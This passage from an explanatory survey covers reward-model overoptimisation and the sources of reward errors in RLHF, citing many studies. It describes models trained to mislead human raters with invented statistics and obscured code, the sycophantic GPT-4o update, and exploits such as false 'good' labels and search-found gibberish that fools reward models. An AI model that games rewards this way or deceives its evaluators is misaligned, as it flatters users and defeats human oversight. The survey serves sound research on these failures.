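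Loosening the constraint again improved the summaries up to a point, then made them worse. With loose constraints, most models peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Length is a common shortcut in preference data, but penalising it didn't remove this rise and fall.

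Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's law, and it is essentially the best-of-n formula. The evidence that true quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula over the other.

The explanation is that the comparisons don't limit how much probability the policy can give to answers nobody compared. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability, one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared answer C with anything. DPO's loss depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered A relative to B, and since the two preferences cancel out, the loss is lowest when A and B stay equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has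 the same loss as one that gives them 5% each and C 90%. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on one comparison in a toy environment, the networks moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

The strong effect of model size they found can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' result for policies, because in DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models overoptimise less.

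### Measurements with newer models and rewards

True quality still rises and then falls in 2026 results, including with rewards that aren't learned from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training on rubric scores and uses separate benchmarks for the gold score. In the medical run for the base method, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the rubric score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Because the benchmarks differ from the training tasks, part of the loss may come from specialising in those tasks rather than from exploiting the rubrics.

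Sometimes the rise is missing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through training with GRPO:

| Step | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

These accuracies are rough because they come from only 84 test questions, but the later result leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. On 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

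The divergences in the table are surprisingly small. Even best-of-2 sampling gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, more than twenty times the value at step 45. If the training software averaged the divergence over words, as such software often does, the figure for whole answers would be much higher. Even so, the peaks that Gao found at several nats don't show how far another policy can safely move with another reward.

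*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality can change in four ways as optimisation continues under best-of-n and similar methods: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise. The fact that a proxy is imperfect does not determine which of these occurs.

Human ratings can show which way the curve sets off. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, which is what an optimal policy under a KL penalty does, and calculated how the average human rating changed. With d again the square root of the divergence, their formula for small changes is

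$$\text{gain} \approx A\,d + B\,d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where J is the human rating, r the proxy score and σ_r the standard deviation of that score. A is therefore √2 times the correlation between proxy and rating, times the spread of the ratings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, A is about 0.7, and a divergence of 0.1 nats gains about 0.2 points before any correction for curvature. If the correlation is negative, quality falls from the start.

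B measures how the curve begins to bend, and it depends on more than the correlation. It is zero when rating and score are jointly normal, as in the regression example, where the expected gain is a straight line in d. When B is negative, the formula has the same form as Gao's best-of-n law. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest, with smaller errors than they got from A alone. But they checked only up to 0.1 nats, about half the divergence of best-of-2, and they stress that a negative B in this range means gains are starting to level off, not that the gain will later fall. Their human data therefore cover only the first part of the curve, not its peak. When they trained a model with DPO and scored it with a reward model instead of human raters, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gave for the same divergence.

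Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This relationship fits their measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%.

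Their theory explains both parts. Suppose that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence of K nats from one that chooses without regard to reward can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root. The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can't tell good from bad among the others. If p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

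$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant, the second limit corresponds to a divergence of 6.4 nats and a gain of 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise these only to 8.7 nats and 4.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase the divergence budget with the logarithm of the data, since a faster increase risks overoptimisation. Their formula levels off where Gao's declines, because theirs describes the most that a given amount of data can support. It has no term for a reward model that systematically overrates some kind of bad answer.

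The evidence on whether overoptimisation affects larger models less is mixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, the rate of hacking fell with model size but was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters under the best reward design and the cleanest data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites both Gao's finding that policy size has a weak effect and earlier evidence that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards. All the curves in this section come from fairly short tasks, most of which involve a single answer to a prompt. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to be worse in long-running agents, but they didn't test any.

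## Where do a reward model's errors come from?

A score can be wrong because people misjudge the response, or because the reward model mispredicts their judgement. If J is the rating that people would give a response on average, the error is

$$r - r^* = (J - r^*) + (r - J)$$

The difference J − r\* is rater error, and r − J is prediction error. Better training and more labels can reduce prediction error but not rater error.

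### Raters approve what looks right

Checking an answer properly can take much longer than a rater has, so raters rely on signs of quality such as fluency, detail and confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure what happens when training optimises for such judgements. In one task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

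For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used PPO with two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments for answers to these questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

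People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. They also accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
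| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant to its answer, but afterwards it invented statistics that convinced people. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness did improve, and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

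The paper became a standard example of RLHF going wrong by itself, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in its set-up. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

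Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, but the original paper doesn't mention cutting the stories.

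The experiment is still good evidence that a policy becomes more persuasive when its grader can't check the answer. But we can learn little from it about how often that happens in ordinary training, where developers would try to give the reward model the information it needs. The critics repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result has a milder version of the same flaw, since the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

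### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

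OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical example shows how a small change in them could change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.60.

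The checks before launch didn't stop the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but their approval was much the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so it could hardly expose that signal's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison run without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

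### Why perfect prediction isn't enough

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the South African reply with four fabricated paragraphs to the plain Ramaphosa answer because it looks more thorough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly must score the fabricated reply ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. If the reference policy writes the two replies equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes the fabricated one about 58 times as often as the plain one. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of the 0.41-point gap more precise.

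In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Whether the program was actually correct predicted the verdict less well, with a correlation of 0.49. Training a model on this reward still made people accept more wrong programs.

A more robust reward model would still learn the errors in raters' judgements, so correcting them requires better judgements, for instance from raters with more time or information.

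### Two rules that fit the same comparisons

Even careful raters leave the reward model with a problem, because the label records which answer they preferred but not why. In the data, better answers may also tend to be longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Take an invented dataset of four comparisons, in which raters always prefer the answer with more useful facts:

| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
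|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 facts, 150 words | 1 fact, 50 words |
| 2 | 4 facts, 200 words | 2 facts, 100 words |
| 3 | 2 facts, 100 words | 1 fact, 50 words |
| 4 | 4 facts, 200 words | 3 facts, 150 words |

Every answer here uses 50 words per fact, so a scoring rule that counts facts gives the same scores as one that ignores facts and divides the word count by 50. The two rules therefore predict the same probability for each choice and have the same loss, as does any weighted average of them.

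Suppose a policy writes a 600-word answer with 3 facts. The rule that counts facts gives it 3 points, one fewer than a 200-word answer with 4 facts. The rule that counts words gives it 12 points, 8 more than the better answer.

More comparisons of the same kind can't separate the rules; the data must include a pair in which raters prefer a short answer to a longer one with fewer facts. Real datasets contain some such pairs, so a rule based on length alone would fit them badly. But a reward model can still give length some weight, especially because length is easier to detect than whether a claim is true. A confident tone can raise the score in the same way if the confident answers in the data were mostly correct. If the tone swayed the raters themselves, the bias is already in J, but the labels look the same in both cases.

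In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far reinforcement learning amplifies such features. In human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the preferred summary was only slightly longer than the rejected one. After training against reward models fitted to those comparisons, the policy's summaries were twice as long, and a measure of copying from the original post had also doubled. Training with a reward for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source.

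Their most surprising case concerns lists. In the comparisons used to train a helpful assistant, about 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones contained lists, so a developer checking the data for a bias towards lists would have found none. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in about half of the outputs. The idea that reward models favour features that accompany quality doesn't fully explain this, and the extra score for lists probably came from how the reward models generalised.

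### Equal accuracy, different scores

In the invented dataset, both rules would score perfectly on a test using more answers of the same kind. Researchers call it underspecification when the data and the usual test do not determine which of several very different models training will produce.

To see how much the random seed matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries at 770 million parameters, accuracy averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

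The models' scores agreed much less on which of several new responses was best. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Some of those responses may have been almost equally good, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a problem. More worryingly, one model's top-scoring responses received significantly lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed, even at 3 billion parameters. As reinforcement learning went on, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

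When two reward models rank two responses in opposite orders, at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models can share errors. Several of the models favoured lists, and combining five of them did not remove that preference.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so its scores may depend on its pretraining in cases that the preference comparisons don't cover. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based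 one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

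The base models differ in the same way before any preference training. To show this, Christian and colleagues used the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If training with some reward turns a policy π₁ into π₂, the formula can be solved for that reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given question. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio is dominated by words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the models are to say each word. The reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with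 size.

They also trained their own reward models from the Llama and Gemma bases, with the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two shrank during the first third of training and then levelled off. In their experiments, closing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. That figure doesn't generalise well, because models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another group's models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that group had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

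There is no basis for calling "Love" a mistake but not "Freedom", so these differences aren't errors in the way that a bonus for padding is. One-word answers are also unlike what chatbots usually write. But the result shows that two reward models trained on the same labels can push policies towards different values, and that we can't tell from the labels which values developers or raters would want.

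### Spread-out hidden states

The way training fits the comparisons can add errors of its own. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace these to the reward model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that its last layer multiplies by a list of weights W to get the score:

$$r = W \cdot h = \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\psi$$

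If we picture the two lists as arrows, the double bars stand for an arrow's length, also called its norm, and ψ is the angle between the arrows. A response can therefore score highly because its hidden state points in the right direction or because its hidden state has a large norm.

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers widens. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2 points and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Training therefore keeps widening the gap even for pairs the model already ranks correctly. In principle it could do this by lengthening W, but Hong and colleagues found that the norm of W stayed close to its initial value of 1. Instead, the distances between hidden states became larger and more uneven during training.

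They argue that this spread makes the reward model overconfident. The model learns to score the two responses in each training pair far apart, and unfamiliar text can then land at an unusual norm and receive an inaccurate score. They use "overoptimisation" to mean that the reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stagnates or gets worse on unseen prompts and responses. Gao and colleagues' curves instead describe a policy that has trained too long.

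The evidence comes from changing the loss and comparing each reward model's rankings with those of a gold reward model. A loss that pushes the scores further apart made the models consistently less accurate. A penalty that keeps the scores near zero made the norms more uniform and brought the rankings closer to the gold model's. Removing the effect of the scores' magnitude made the results worse, so some of the variation carries useful information.

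This is evidence that the spread contributes to the problem, but it doesn't establish Hong and colleagues' claim that the spread is the main source, because each new loss changes more than the norms. The average norms they plot for familiar and unfamiliar text also differ by at most about 7%. At a fixed angle, a 7% longer hidden state changes the score by only 7%, so much of the error on unfamiliar text probably comes from the hidden state's direction.

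### How training enlarges small errors

Reward models make more errors on unfamiliar responses, even before any optimisation against them. Hong and colleagues tested their reward models on new prompts, using responses from the 17 language models that had supplied the training data and from four other models. For a standard reward model, agreement with the gold ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.705 on responses from the original 17 models and 0.587 on responses from the other four. Ignoring ties, the share of response pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 15% to 21%.

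The four new models had no connection with the reward model's mistakes. A policy in training does, because it moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. The optimal-policy formula shows how fast the average error grows. Let t = 1/β, so that t = 0 is the reference policy and a larger t means stronger optimisation. Increasing t raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lowers the rest, in proportion to the difference, so

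$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(e, r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(e, r^*)$$

The variance can't be negative, so the average error rises with every increase in t unless the reward model tends to underrate good responses by enough to offset the variance. This is true even if overrating and underrating cancelled out exactly at the start.

Suppose the errors average zero under the reference policy, have a standard deviation of 0.5, and are normally distributed and independent of true quality. Their variance then stays at 0.25 as the policy changes. At β = 0.1, t is 10 and the average response is overrated by 2.5 points, five times the standard deviation. True quality also rises if it varied under the reference policy. But when the policy's answers differ in length and are all about equally good, training with a reward model that favors longer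 answers can select only for length.

Even a slight bias can therefore greatly change a policy's output. Suppose that 8% of the reference policy's answers contain lists, and that the reward model scores an answer 0.24 points higher if it has a list. For two otherwise equal answers, that bonus raises the predicted chance that a rater prefers the one with a list from 50% to only 56%, which would be hard to notice in a test of accuracy. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses lists in about half of its answers.

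## How do current reward models fare when their flaws are searched for?

A reward model with a slight preference for lists can score well on an accuracy test, and a policy trained with it can still learn to fill its answers with lists. Whether a test exposes such flaws depends on where its responses come from.

| Test | Source of the responses | Grade of robustness it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | Answers collected in advance | Low average error |
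| Harmless rewording | The same answers with changes that shouldn't affect their ranking | Low average error after a small distribution shift, which is part of local robustness |
| Search | Whatever text a search finds by using the reward model's own scores | Worst-case robustness |

None of these tests directly measures whether a reward model's errors stay bounded while the policy remains within a given divergence of the reference policy. A fixed reward model must meet this condition to be used for a whole training run. A search could measure this if it penalized divergence, but the main search study of 2026 did not penalize it.

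### Fixed comparisons

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published RewardBench, the first widely used accuracy test for reward models, in 2024. By the end of the year, the best models ranked 95% of its response pairs correctly. Some of that success may have come from training data that overlapped with the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one leading model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the test's prompts.

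*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unreleased questions that people typed to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Five parts of the test cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green.

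Models scored about 20 points lower on the 2025 paper's test than on the original. The top score was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Chinese developer Skywork. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model used as a judge, scored 79.5%. The Skywork model got 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. In a third of the precise-instruction cases, it gave its highest score to an answer that broke the instruction.

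### Accuracy and the results of training

Scores on RewardBench 2 predict the results of best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This is not too surprising, since in both tasks a reward model chooses from answers that a language model wrote without regard to the reward model's scores.

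The relationship between benchmark score and policy performance was weaker in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. Poor reward models gave poor results, but all the suitable ones scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2 brought the policy to about the same level. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

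They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which is a sensible way to compare how useful reward models are but leaves out any decline after the peak. Two reward models could therefore look equally good even if one led to severe overoptimisation a little later. An earlier comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

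Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy alone can't predict these results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy currently writes:

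$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]$$

Suppose a policy gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers to the South African question equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.000025 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, plain gradient training without a penalty starts 100 times more slowly with the first model.

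For language models in general, the time needed for a given gain in true reward is provably at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

A less accurate reward model can therefore be better for training. For example, a reward model might score the best of ten replies far above the rest but rank the other nine in exactly the wrong order. It gets only 9 of the 45 pairs right, or 20%. Training with it can still reach the best reply quickly, while training with a reward model that ranks all ten correctly but gives them nearly equal scores could take arbitrarily long.

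Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory also hold for GRPO, even though dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores might seem to avoid this problem. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may train one policy quickly and another slowly. This may partly explain why reward models with high benchmark scores did badly with an unrelated policy.

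These results mostly concern how fast a policy improves. A reward model with low variance wastes computing power, but it doesn't by itself reward bad answers.

### The same answers in different words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or a meaningless web address. Others imitated ordinary noise, including typing errors, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. A third group was specific to code, mathematics or safety.

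The researchers tested ten leading reward models from December 2024 and GPT-4o. These are some of the accuracies before and after the changes, where guessing gives 50%:

| Change | Skywork 8B (older version) | GRM 8B | InternLM2 20B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 90% → 88% | 89% → 89% | 84% → 83% |
| Automatic paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 90% → 78% | 88% → 80% | 85% → 79% |
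| Letters replaced by near-identical ones from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 90% → 51% | 88% → 53% | 85% → 76% |
| Format of right and wrong mathematical answers swapped | 95% → 73% | 91% → 86% | 94% → 95% | 79% → 59% |
| Right code labelled "bad" and wrong code labelled "good" | 93% → 22% | 96% → 32% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 69% |

Accuracy far below 50% means that the change reliably pushes the reward model towards the wrong answer. After the researchers added false labels to the code, the older Skywork model ranked the faulty program higher in almost four out of five pairs. When they labelled both programs "bad", its accuracy didn't fall, so the false labels must have changed the ranking. A policy trained on this model could therefore raise its score by writing approving comments about its own code.

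The mathematics result shows how a fixed test can overstate a reward model's ability. In every mathematics pair in the original RewardBench, the correct solution had its final answer in a box and the wrong one had it under a heading. A reward model could get some of these pairs right from the layout alone. A policy trained on a reward model that relied on layout could then raise its score by putting its answers in boxes, whether or not they were correct.

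The changes also altered the models' ranking. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that scored best on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

The drops measured for paraphrasing may be somewhat too large, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and nobody could guarantee that they kept the exact meaning. If two answers differ in one small detail, a careless paraphrase can remove the detail that made one better. This problem doesn't explain the results for lookalike letters or false labels.

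Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand, without looking for the weaknesses of any particular model, and they expected targeted changes to do more damage. But the results are evidence against local robustness only to the extent that a policy would produce similar changes. Reinforcement learning can easily teach a policy a new format or tone, but is less likely to teach it to use Cyrillic letters.

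### Convincing wrong answers

A test can also use fixed answers that contain errors typical of reward hacking. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such test, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the reasoning, and law students reviewed the rewritten answers. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a preference for length couldn't explain the results. The remaining pairs came from an existing test with off-topic or polished but faulty answers.

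Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. Six of the models scored 100% on one type of broken reasoning. When the flaw was a missing caveat, however, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. In the South African example, such a model would tend to prefer "Cyril Ramaphosa" alone to the same answer with advice to check a recent source, so a policy trained on it would learn to sound more certain than it should.

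Larger models weren't reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9%, below a 3-billion-parameter model from another family at 82.8%. The models also differ in training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The test doesn't include the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that came first on RewardBench 2.

RewardHackBench tests for more difficult errors than an ordinary accuracy test does, but its answers are still fixed. The researchers chose flaws they already knew about, and a policy in training may find others.

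### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce text that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores highly. This search had access only to the reward model's scores, not its parameters. They deliberately took the search outside normal language and ran it in two versions.

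They then compared the results on 100 prompts, with eight outputs for each prompt and GPT-5's answers as a reference:

| Text | Average score | Outputs that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| First search | +33.6 | 97.6% |
| Second search | +43.8 | 100% |

The high-scoring texts were repetitive fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages. One contained no story but scored 43.75 when judged as a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, higher than the 30.63 given to GPT-5's story.

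The second search's gibberish scores on average 26 points higher than GPT-5's responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large would mean that raters prefer GPT-5's response only about four times in a trillion. No human data could have taught the model this, so it must come from how the network generalises to text unlike its training data.

The reward model gave random text low scores, as it should, and none of the 800 random samples outscored GPT-5. This rules out the simpler explanation that the model scores all unfamiliar text unpredictably, because some random samples should then have scored highly too. A developer who tested the model only on random text would have concluded that it handles gibberish well.

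Sampling can't rule out such errors because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{10{,}000}$ sequences of 2,000 tokens. If only one in $10^{100}$ of them were badly overrated, random sampling would almost certainly never find one, even though more than $10^{10{,}000}$ would exist. A search can find them by keeping whatever raises the score a little and building on it. Before training, the second version of the search averaged −18.2 and about 1% of its outputs beat GPT-5, but by the end of training all of them did.

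The search also worked on a Skywork reward model built on Qwen. The two versions averaged +16.9 and +14.8 on it, compared with +8.1 for GPT-5. So the flaw isn't specific to one base model, although both reward models come from the same developer.

This is clear evidence that neither model is robust in the worst case, but much weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the search had no KL penalty and a chatbot in training starts from fluent answers. Suppose a reference policy gave each token of a particular 2,000-token gibberish text a one-in-ten chance, which is probably too high. The natural logarithm of the text's probability would be about −4,600. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 26 points adds only 260 to that logarithm, so the optimal policy would still practically never write the text. The bonus could make up for the low probability only if β were below about 0.006.

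Many different gibberish texts may score highly, which raises the chance of producing one of them, but a good chatbot rarely writes anything like them. Without a penalty, the main protections are the policy's starting point and the limited length of the run. These sometimes fail, as in Gleave and colleagues' example of reward models that gave gibberish high scores during RLHF.

People also notice gibberish easily. Fluent errors are more worrying in ordinary training, because a policy has to change less to produce them and raters may miss them.

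### Progress with better reward models

There is some evidence that reward models are outgrowing simpler weaknesses. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes RM-Bench as a test of whether reward models notice subtle changes in content and resist biases towards style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for several generations and sizes of Skywork models. These are the scores on the hard part of the test:

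| Reward model | Parameters | Hard comparisons ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama | 8 billion | 49.3% |
| Skywork V2, Llama | 1 billion | 57.8% |
| Skywork V2, Llama | 3 billion | 67.8% |
| Skywork V2, Llama | 8 billion | 86.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama, with 40 million preference pairs | 8 billion | 93.5% |

The improvement from 49.3% to 93.5% at the same size is large, and bigger models did better within the V2 family. The older Skywork model is also the one that did so badly on falsely labelled code, so results from 2024 may be too pessimistic about newer models. But the 8-billion-parameter model that scored 86.5% here also preferred gibberish to GPT-5's answers, so it was not robust to a search even though it had become much better at resisting style biases.

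### The example of Go

Go programs show that a system can be extremely capable and still have serious flaws. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a better Go player. Its most successful strategy led KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then fail to detect that the group was in danger. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it without help from a computer.

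In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the attack, another trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and one with a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

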